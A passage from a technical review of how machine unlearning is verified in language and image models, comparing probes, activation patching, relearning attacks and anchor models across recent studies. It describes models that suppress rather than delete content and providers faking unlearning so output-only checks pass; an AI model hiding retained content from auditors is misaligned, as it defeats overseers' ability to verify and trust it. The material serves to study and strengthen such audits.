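"Capability kept" is the original model's perplexity on other text divided by the new model's. Rupa and Andy conclude that the methods change what the model outputs but not what it encodes, because probe accuracy stays nearly the same while recall drops by anywhere from almost nothing to 62 nats.

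The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. RMU hardly reduced recall, so there was little forgetting to test with the probe, and gradient ascent destroyed the model. The probe accuracies all equal 12, 13 or 14 out of 14, which is consistent with classifying seven memorized texts and seven paraphrases once each. If so, the probe's scores for RMU and the untouched model differ by only one text.

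With so few texts, a probe can score very well by chance. Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times and found that the 95th percentile of the resulting accuracies was also 0.929. About one in twenty probes with shuffled labels therefore does at least as well as the probe did on the untouched model and on three of the unlearned ones. The comparison is imperfect because the chance figure takes the best accuracy from layers two to six, while the table uses only the last layer, which should make high scores by chance rarer. But if the test can barely distinguish the untouched model from chance, it can't show that unlearning left the memorized texts in place.

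### Imitating a model without the secrets

Rupa and Andy's better evidence comes from a much smaller model with four layers, which they could compare with a second network of the same design, the teacher. They trained the small model on nine openings with fixed secret continuations and nine control openings. The teacher trained on all 18 openings but saw a new random continuation each time, so it had no fixed text to memorize.

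They then trained the first model to imitate the teacher's next-token probabilities, a process called distillation. The secrets did not appear in this training. Afterwards, the probability of the secrets was at most a few in 100,000, down from about 0.98, and the model predicted other text almost exactly as well as before. By any output test, this is excellent unlearning. The probe gave these accuracies:

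| Model | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.656 | 0.739 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After distillation | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| Teacher | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.533 |

The probe's highest accuracy is 0.922 on the distilled model, at layer 3, and 0.661 on the teacher, at the embedding. The embedding is the input to the first layer, and the probe scores about the same there on all three models. At layer 3, its accuracy on the teacher is 0.589. Differences in wording can't explain this gap, because the probe reads the same 18 openings in both models. The distilled model behaves like the teacher, but its hidden states are still much like those it had before distillation.

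The probe only distinguishes openings that used to have secrets from those that didn't. A model could keep that distinction after losing the secrets, much as a known-entity feature can stay active after the facts about a person are gone. The result shows that imitation left a trace of memorization, but not that the model still encodes the secret text. It also comes from one tiny model with 18 openings.

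### When a probe gets every answer wrong

The Pythia table lists an accuracy of 1.000 for PGA, even though PGA trains the model to defeat the probe. That figure comes from reversing the answers of a new probe trained after PGA, which classified every held-out text wrongly and so had a raw accuracy of 0.000. A probe with no information should be right about half the time. One that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its answers. An auditor who looked only at the raw accuracy might miss this and conclude that nothing was left.

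Rupa and Andy therefore report corrected accuracy, the larger of the raw accuracy and one minus the raw accuracy. The reversal also appeared in other models after PGA or a related method:

| Model | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M, average of four runs | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.417 | 0.583 |

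The correction turns unlucky guesses into apparent successes, so with seven held-out texts, a probe that only guesses has an average corrected accuracy of 0.656. Auditors should therefore compare corrected accuracy with shuffled-label results corrected in the same way, not with 0.5.

The test's design may also cause some of the reversal. PGA shrinks the differences between memorized texts and their paraphrases along the probe's direction, and these differences may end up averaging zero. Suppose three pairs have differences of +2, −1 and −1. If the auditor holds out the first pair, the probe learns from the other two that memorized texts have lower values, which is wrong for the first pair. If the auditor holds out either of the others, the remaining differences average +0.5, so the probe learns that memorized texts have higher values and is wrong again. The probe therefore gets every pair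 wrong even though memorized texts and paraphrases have the same average.

Reversing the answers would give a perfect score on these three pairs, but it might not identify a memorized text that PGA never trained on. So an accuracy near zero is no evidence of erasure, but it isn't conclusive evidence of retention either. Testing memorized texts that the developer didn't use during unlearning would help settle the question.

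PGA's success also depends on which hidden states the auditor examines, because PGA changes only the one at the last token. When Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead, a new linear probe reached accuracies of 0.914 to 0.955 in the middle layers. A version of PGA trained on those averages lowered the linear probe's accuracy to about 0.55, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.70 to 0.79, and the linear probe still reached 0.929 in the last layer.

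### Checking that an update took place

A provider can make a model's outputs pass an unlearning check while leaving its hidden states unchanged. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested three verifiers that use only outputs on image classifiers that faked unlearning in this way (*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*). The verifiers accepted 97.0% of the fakes when the request was to forget a whole class and 97.7% when it was to forget individual images.

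Their alternative is Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). It runs the same images through the original and the unlearned model and measures four changes in the hidden states:

- which units are active
- how far the direction of the hidden state has moved
- whether an image still has the same nearest neighbors among a set of reference images
- whether it has become less similar to reference images of its own class, relative to other images

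Any update to a model can cause such changes, so RUV also measures them on images that the provider was supposed to keep. It then shuffles the "forget" and "keep" labels many times to see how large a difference between the two groups could arise by chance. The model passes if at least two of the four differences exceed the chance threshold.

RUV was correct 98.9% of the time for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It also usually rejected models that had unlearned the wrong images and models that had trained further on the requested images with their correct labels. Without the images that the provider was supposed to keep, accuracy in one set of experiments fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

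RUV's verdict counts as correct if it accepts a model that went through a real unlearning procedure and rejects one that didn't. Zhou and colleagues count SCRUB and SalUn as real procedures, and when whole CIFAR-10 classes were unlearned, RUV accepted 99.2% of the SCRUB models and 99.0% of the SalUn models. Yet SCRUB left a network's hidden states further from a retrained network's than the original's were, and after SalUn a probe could still recognize the forgotten class with 92.6% accuracy. RUV verifies that the provider made an update aimed at the requested data, but that update may still leave much of the content in place.

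RUV can also accept partial compliance. In one experiment, the researchers removed only 75% of the images they were asked to remove, then retrained the networks. RUV accepted 84.2% of these networks for class requests and 64.7% for requests about individual images.

An auditor can use RUV without the model's weights, but must be able to run both models and trust that the hidden states are authentic. RUV also requires the original model and the forgotten images, which the provider may have a duty to delete. Zhou and colleagues tested RUV only on image classifiers and left generative models to future work. A language model would be harder to check this way because its forget set may be a few sentences whose subject and style also appear throughout the retain set.

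## Trying to bring unlearned content back

A trace of the forgotten content in an unlearned model's hidden states may be too faint or too general to recover the content from. Researchers therefore also try to reverse the unlearning, either by putting features back into the hidden states or by training the model a little further. If the content returns, the unlearning may only have suppressed it. But the attempt itself may have supplied the content, so researchers should check that the same attempt fails on a reference model.

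### Putting a class's features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues tried the first approach on a vision transformer, an image classifier that cuts each picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, and fine-tuned it on two ten-class datasets. They then applied unlearning methods to make it forget birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

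They then looked for the features that represent the forgotten class at layers 8, 9 and 10:

1. They run images through an SAE and discard features that never activate or always activate.
2. They give each remaining feature an F1 score for the class. For example, if 60% of the images that activate a feature show birds, and 80% of bird images activate it, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.69.
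3. They keep the 20 highest-scoring features for CIFAR-10 and the 40 highest-scoring for ImageNette.
4. They pair each feature in the original model with its counterpart in the unlearned model, using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching.

These features are specific to the chosen class. Setting them to zero in the original network lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one point.

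To restore the class, the researchers run the same image through both models and change each chosen feature in the unlearned one:

new value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value)

Setting α = 1 would copy the feature's original value, but the researchers used α = 10. If a feature's value is 0.1 in the unlearned model and 0.9 in the original, the new value is 0.1 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.1, nine times the original activation. The SAE's decoder turns the edited features back into a hidden state, and the unlearned model's remaining layers process it. If the model now answers "bird", the researchers conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

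The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before restoration, and the highest accuracy after restoration at any of the three layers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, restored | ImageNette, before | ImageNette, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
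| RandomLabel | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Seven of the eleven methods other than retraining exceed 80% on both datasets, and Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods suppress a class without deleting it.

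### The retrained network fails too

The first row undermines this conclusion. The researchers made the network in that row by training the pretrained network on all of CIFAR-10 except the birds, so it is the reference model for this forget set. Yet restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Only three methods scored higher on CIFAR-10, and only by 0.4 points. The test therefore detects almost nothing in the unlearned networks that it doesn't also detect in the reference model.

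Jang and colleagues attribute the high score to pretraining. ImageNet-21K contains many pictures of birds, so the network could have learned to represent birds before it saw CIFAR-10. That is plausible, but the high score would then be a false alarm for anyone testing whether the CIFAR-10 images had left a trace. Pretraining also explains only part of the score, because it could teach the network's hidden states to represent birds, but retraining gave the new output layer no images labeled "bird". Perhaps the amplified features push the hidden state so far from the nine classes the network did learn that it picks "bird" by elimination.

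Another explanation is that the intervention supplies the answer. The inserted values come from the original model, which recognized the bird. With α = 10, the restoration formula simplifies to

new value = 10 × original value − 9 × unlearned value

The new value therefore falls as the unlearned model's own activation rises. For an original value of 0.9, the new value is 0.9 if the unlearned model has kept all of it and 9 if the model has lost the feature completely. The test inserts the largest values for the features the model has retained least, which is the opposite of what a test for leftover content should do.

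Training a network from random weights, with no birds at any stage, would separate the two explanations. If restoration still brought it above 95%, pretraining couldn't be the reason. An easier check would be to insert the bird features into pictures of airplanes. If the network then called the airplanes birds, its success on real birds would be little evidence of what it had retained. The experiment doesn't include this check, because the published code changes only images of the forgotten class. Boosting randomly chosen features by the same amount would show whether the choice of features matters.

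### Why resetting layers gives 0%

EU-K is the only method that shows no restoration, which Jang and colleagues treat as effective deletion. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It resets the last k layers, retrains them on the retain set, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

If the tested layer is one of those earlier layers, its hidden states are identical in the original and unlearned models. The difference in the restoration formula is then zero for every feature, so the test changes nothing and accuracy stays at 0%. This result would suggest deletion even though the hidden states had lost nothing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes a related point about a small model network, where freezing the part that forms the hidden states guarantees that they are preserved.

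If the tested layer is one of the reset layers, the result is better evidence of deletion, but it could also mean that the new layers never learned to respond to the old features. Jang and colleagues don't report k, so the 0% doesn't distinguish these cases. The same problem would affect Gao and colleagues' classifiers in which unlearning changed only the final layer, because they would have nothing to restore, even though a new final layer could still identify the forgotten class.

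Restoration can therefore raise a false alarm or miss content that is fully intact. It also sometimes damages the network. For Bad-T on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on birds from 9.5% to 0.6% or less at every layer.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) try to bring back a forgotten class without the original model or any real images. They generate random vectors and feed them to the unlearned network's output layer as if they were hidden states. Vectors that the layer classifies confidently keep the labels it gives them, and the least confident ones get the label of the forgotten class. They retrain only the output layer on these vectors, then test the network on real images. They point out that retraining on labeled examples of the forgotten class may teach the network that class from scratch, a problem that random vectors largely avoid.

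They also subtract a matched retrained network's score on the same test, a comparison missing from the restoration results. Several unlearning methods left the class recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than retraining did.

### Letting the original model read the unlearned one

Three of Jang's coauthors later applied the transfer to language models in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) inserts the unlearned model's hidden states into the original model, which can still use them. If the original model can still predict the unlearned answer, the inserted states contained enough information to recover it.

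The original model might also work out the answer from the hidden states that the researchers left in place. They therefore start with a baseline. They insert a reference model's hidden states at one layer and measure how far the answer's average log-probability falls. Then they do the same with the unlearned model:

erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the reference model

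The erasure score limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, ignores layers where the reference model lowers the log-probability by 0.05 or less, and gives more weight to layers where the drop is larger. In one example, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference model's states lowered its log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.299, so the erasure score for that layer was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, because unlearning had changed the format of the hidden states and the output layer could no longer decode them.

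The researchers tested the score on 30 small Llama models trained with the forget set from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, and 30 trained without it. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best output test. This advantage is modest, and output tests already do well on this test set.

The score also varied within a single model. One model trained to answer "I don't know" had an average erasure of 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.025 for people's names. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss this difference.

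Because the ratio can't exceed 1, a model with scrambled hidden states gets the same perfect score as one that never saw the data. Lee and colleagues advise also checking the model's general abilities. A developer without a reference model can still rank methods by the unlearned model's drop alone, which put 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the ratio did. But the drop alone doesn't show how close any of them is to a model that never saw the data.

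### Relearning some facts and testing others

The simplest relearning test is to fine-tune a model on the forgotten content and measure how quickly the content returns. But any model learns what it trains on, so quick recovery means little without a reference model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by training on some forgotten facts and testing on others.

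They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from randomness in training. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

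Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They randomly split the facts into a larger set, T, and a smaller set, V. In the experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157.
3. They make the model unlearn both sets.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
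5. They test it on V.

The facts in T neither contain nor imply those in V, so a model that does much better than guessing on V must still have stored V's facts. Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, including those in V. The design also allows much more fine-tuning than a test that retrains the model on the facts being tested, where more training makes it more likely that the model is relearning the answers.

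The main experiments used Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used ordinary prose, while relearning and testing used multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared each unlearned model with the original after the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V / original model's accuracy on V

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when retain-set accuracy had fallen by no more than 5%. On the set of historical years, even when RMU was strong enough to lower retain-set accuracy to 25%, relearning still brought back much of the forgotten material.

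The recovery rate slightly overstates how much content survives unlearning, because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose the original model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. A model that retained none of the content would still get about 25% right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean about 70% correct answers, which is still more than four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

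The researchers also checked that a model can't learn V from T. They invented random birthdays for random names, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on T. Its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also hid birthdays in a model by training its first half on them and then unlearning them only in its second half. Relearning raised accuracy from 35% to 83%.

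With ordinary unlearning of the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which would make them easier to remove. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but unlearning may also look more thorough on benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, than it would for a novel or a phone number learned in pretraining.

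A failed retraining attack doesn't prove that the content was removed. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also needs many independent facts that the developer unlearned in the same way. For verbatim text, an auditor could retrain on some of the unlearned passages and test for the others, but if the developer unlearned only one phone number, the auditor would have nothing to train on.

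Later work has found similar weaknesses using this kind of split. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common methods to Llama 3.2 3B until accuracy on the forget set was 0%. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set then raised accuracy on the rest above 60% in the worst case. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's attack and also compares two methods at points where they have nearly the same accuracy on forgotten facts. Otherwise, a method that forgot less to begin with can seem more robust because its accuracy has less room to rise.

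### Sentences of the same form

A model can relearn forgotten content even from training data unrelated to its subject. Earlier research mostly attributed relearning to overlap in topic, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences matters more.

In one experiment, a Llama 2 model unlearned ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then was tested on their full names after further training on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set brought the forgotten names back more reliably with all three unlearning methods. When the model had unlearned the names through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of them, while the second recovered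 names after a few updates.

The comparison is more striking because questions about the same authors can contain their names, as in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". Questions about other authors don't contain those names, so relearning from these questions can't have taught the model the names directly.

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the wording of the answers, which all followed a pattern like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on this wording more than on the names, and when relearning restored the wording, the names came back too. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways and then ran 50 steps of unlearning, training on similar sentences no longer recovered any names. An auditor should therefore include relearning data with the same sentence patterns as the forgotten text, because testing only with data on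 the same topic could miss content that is easy to recover.

### Recovery, collapse and the reference model

A model may also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) distinguish four outcomes by whether the forgotten content can return and whether performance on the retain set collapses. The ideal is permanent forgetting without a collapse.

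In one experiment, Yi-6B, an open language model, unlearned research abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests and was then fine-tuned on the whole forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
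| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

At the lower learning rate, relearning brought everything back. The best evidence that the content had been suppressed comes from the retain set. Relearning didn't include those texts, yet it raised accuracy on them from 6.2% to 65.0% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent, so that model must have kept most of the abilities it seemed to have lost. The forget-set figures alone don't prove suppression, because the model had just trained on those texts again, and some scores exceed the original. At the higher rate, gradient ascent and random labels destroyed the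 model, so its failure to relearn isn't evidence for or against selective removal.

Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to remove content permanently without collapsing the model. It lowered forget-set accuracy to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. However, this is a much weaker attack than relearning on the forget set, and retain-set accuracy had already fallen by 14 points. Compressing a model's weights to fewer bits can also bring forgotten content back.

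*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also found that a model can seem to resist relearning because it is damaged. In Llama-3.1-8B models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, relearning raised accuracy by 27 points after RMU and by 30 points after a variant of RMU. Models whose general behavior had collapsed recovered little. Good forgetting scores don't guarantee resistance either. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one TOFU test, well ahead of its rivals, but one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set still weakened the unlearning.

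Two other studies from 2026 compare unlearned models with a model retrained without the forget set, which most relearning tests don't do. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on TOFU's forget set again and found that those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the content rapidly. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but its models still relearned the content faster than the retrained model did.

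*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how short an opening each model needed to complete an answer. The reference model remained poor at completing answers from short openings throughout the fine-tuning, and one version of NPO with a different weight-update rule stayed close to it. This is the best result a relearning test can give, although other data or longer training might still bring the content back.

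## Testing the tests on models whose contents are known

A probe, a logit lens or a relearning test can verify removal only if it gives different results when content has been removed than when it has only been suppressed. Researchers can check this by running each test on anchor models, whose contents they know by construction.

### Models with and without the facts

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small Llama models on facts about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, in formats such as biographies and question-answer pairs, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. They measured how well 12 output tests separated the two groups. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, and the best result came from TOFU's own test, which compares false answers with a paraphrased true one.

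Measures of a model's internals are not always better than tests of its outputs. Lee and colleagues used groups of the same kind to test their erasure score and other internal measures. The logit lens reached 0.927, but CKA, which Yong and colleagues had used to compare image classifiers, reached only 0.648, lower than all 12 output tests. A measure of how strongly each weight affects the loss reached 0.712, lower than 11 of them.

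The 60 models include none trained to withhold facts that they store, and such models are the most important case for verifying unlearning. A test could therefore separate these groups perfectly and still fail to detect suppression.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, consider true reference models too expensive, so they compare different subjects within the same model. They subtract the hidden state of an anonymized question from that of the original question. They expect the resulting vectors to point in similar directions for a subject the model knows and to scatter for one it doesn't. In all ten models they tested, the vectors scattered much less for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions cover at least five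 people, since TOFU has only 20 questions per author. That difference alone might scatter the vectors, even in a model that knew every author. Anchor models avoid this problem because researchers can ask every model the same questions.

### Adding suppressed models

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provides the missing case. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. Every city is a single token, so the model's answer, the logit lens and a probe all concern the same token. The unlearned models had to forget 48 of the people and remember 60. The other 48 were controls that no model was trained on. Random guessing among the cities is right 8.3% of the time.

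Kaleem used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 596 million, and made three kinds of anchor model from each:

- The original model learned the birth cities of the forget and retain people through fine-tuning, and answered every question about the forget people correctly.
- The reference model went through the same fine-tuning without the forget people, and answered 2% to 6% of the questions about them correctly. Kaleem trained three of these from different random seeds.
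- The suppressed models started as copies of the original and went through NPO, but with their lower layers frozen. Kaleem froze the first 9 or 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers, and the first 21 or 27 of Qwen3's 28.

The frozen layers produce exactly the same hidden states as in the original model, so whatever those states encoded must still be there.

A model that has forgotten more may also be more damaged. Kaleem therefore stopped each unlearning run at the first checkpoint that met three conditions. The model had to answer at most 15% of the forget questions correctly, keep at least 80% of the original model's accuracy on questions about the retain people, and have a perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 20% above the original's.

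Each test gives every forgotten person a score, and the AUROC measures how well those scores separate a suppressed model from a reference model.

| Test | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, wording used in training | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Correct answers, new wording | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in the middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |
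| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.65–0.80 |

The relearning range is for both models combined. An auditor who only asked questions would conclude that the suppressed models had forgotten the facts, while the other three tests show that they haven't. Differences between training runs don't explain this, because the other two GPT-2 reference models scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first on every test Kaleem ran on them.

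The frozen layers make this an easy test for methods that read those layers. A logit lens applied to a frozen layer gives the same reading before and after unlearning, so its success shows only that it works on a model that readily outputs the facts. It might still fail on content hidden by a method such as RMU, which changes the hidden states. The probe's results at the last layer are more informative because unlearning did change that layer.

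### Where probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the same tests to ordinary unlearning methods, which can change more of the model. Few runs met the three conditions. Gradient difference never met them, and RMU met them only on Qwen3, after a longer run. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. On Qwen3, Kaleem accepted three NPO runs after raising the perplexity limit from 20% to 35%. For the relearning test, Kaleem trained on half of the forgotten people and tested on the other half, as in Deeb and Roger's design.

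| Method | Linear probe | Logit lens | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO on GPT-2 (two runs) | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.69 |
| NPO on Qwen3 (three runs) | 0.54–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU on Qwen3 (one run) | 0.50–0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes from the relearning scores that all the unlearned models relearn the facts much faster than a model never trained on them. The probes, however, suggest that the facts are gone. On Qwen3, they identified the right city for 10% of the people the model was meant to forget after RMU and for 11% to 17% after NPO, compared with 10% in the reference model.

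The tests give clearly different results for RMU. Its relearning score is higher than that of any suppressed model, and the logit lens also shows a partial trace. Perhaps RMU destroyed the linear pattern that the probe detects but left the weights close enough to the original model's for brief training to restore it. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that RMU looked robust against linear classifiers but not against their trained output layers.

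For NPO on Qwen3, the evidence is weaker than Kaleem suggests. With 48 people in each group, the AUROC of a useless test has a standard error of about 0.06, so scores of 0.58 to 0.61 are less than two standard errors above 0.5. The probe scored just as high at the last layer. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one reference model, so we don't know how much these scores vary between reference models.

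Kaleem's other comparison puts each model on a scale where the reference is 0 and the original is 1. The relearning scores on Qwen3 are hard to interpret because the original already answers almost every question and has little accuracy left to gain. NPO scores between 0.70 and 0.84, which would otherwise suggest a large effect, and RMU scores 3.2. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the reference and the original barely differ.

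If only the RMU result holds up, a developer still shouldn't treat a probe at chance level as proof of removal, even if the probe has passed the anchor test, as this one had.

### An answer that is too improbable

The result that counts most against internal tests comes from an output measure, the log-probability of the correct city.

Suppose one of the forgotten people was born in Cairo. A model never trained on data about this person has no information that distinguishes Cairo from Oslo or Rome. It may give a wrong city such a high probability that Cairo becomes improbable, but averaged over many people, the true city should be no less probable than the other cities the model doesn't favor. NPO, in contrast, lowers the probability of the true answer, and nothing keeps that probability from falling below the reference model's level.

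In Kaleem's experiment, the average log-probability of the true city was −9.0 nats in the GPT-2 reference model, but far lower after NPO (−33 and −36) and in the suppressed models (−28 and −46). Some of this drop is general damage to the model. To separate out that damage, Kaleem measured the same drop for the control people, whom no model ever saw. The table shows all drops in nats, relative to the reference model.

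| Unlearned model | Drop for control people | Additional drop for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 |

Even the smallest additional drop, 6.7 nats, makes the true city about 800 times less probable. The AUROC against the reference was between 0.10 and 0.17 for all 11 unlearned models. Scores this far below 0.5 are informative, because reversing the direction of the measure gives 0.83 to 0.90. The measure therefore separates the suppressed models from the reference about as well as the last-layer probe does, and it also detects the NPO and RMU models that the probe misses.

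This test needs token probabilities but not hidden states, because a probability of e⁻³³ is too small to estimate by sampling answers. It also needs a reference model, because it is hard to guess what log-probability a model that hasn't learned the answer would give it. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 12 cities would give each one −2.5 nats, but the reference models averaged −9.0 on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. The log-probability also varies between training runs. On Qwen3, the AUROC between two reference models could be as far from 0.5 as 0.37 or 0.63.

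Dorna and colleagues found a similar excess with other measures. On their forgetting score, where higher means less detectable knowledge, the reference model scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97. Gradient difference scored only 0.003 out of 1 for privacy because its outputs differed so much from the reference model's.

An improbable answer shows that a model differs from the reference, but it doesn't prove that anyone can recover the fact. If the true city had become less probable than the other 11 for the same person, an attacker could find it by picking the least probable one. The weights would also not meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, because a different birth city would have led to different weights.

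Kaleem had no model that had learned the facts and then verifiably lost them, so it is unknown whether the log-probability test would pass a model after successful unlearning or flag every model trained to avoid an answer.

### Measuring how far hidden states moved

An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study used a simpler rule. It counted the change from unlearning as specific to the forgotten facts if the hidden states for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for control people.

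Kaleem tested this rule on LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a chosen property from a set of hidden states. After LEACE, a probe's accuracy on the cities was zero at every layer, which is below the 8.3% expected from guessing and so may be another case of reversed answers. Yet on GPT-2 the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected a known erasure at every layer. On Qwen3, it accepted LEACE only from layer 21 up. It also accepted one of the suppressed models at the last layer, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below hadn't changed.

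The rule fails because the distance an edit moves a hidden state doesn't measure how much information the edit removes. Suppose a hidden state is (10, 10, 0.5) and only the third number encodes the city. Setting that number to zero moves the state by 0.5 and erases the city. Changing the first number from 10 to 7 moves the state six times as far but leaves the information about the city intact.

Testing on a model whose contents are known can also reveal mistakes. In the earlier version of the study, a bug in how the software padded short prompts made the original GPT-2 model appear to answer only 38% of the forget questions. After Kaleem fixed it, the figure was 100%. In an ordinary audit, where the model's contents are unknown, an auditor could easily mistake the effect of such a bug for forgetting.

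A single author ran this small experiment on models with at most 0.6 billion parameters, using 48 forgotten facts of one token each. The models learned these facts through brief fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found signs that such facts are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. The suppressed models also represent only one way of hiding content. Neither Kaleem nor Lee and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder, so their studies don't show whether sparse features can distinguish a suppressed model from a reference model.

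### Certifying unlearning without a reference model

Developers rarely have a reference model, so a practical certificate would have to work without one. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built reference models to test certificates that don't use them. They took nine small models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, which gave 45 test cases. In each case, a model learned four invented facts to forget later and four to keep. They then produced 820 unlearned models with various methods.

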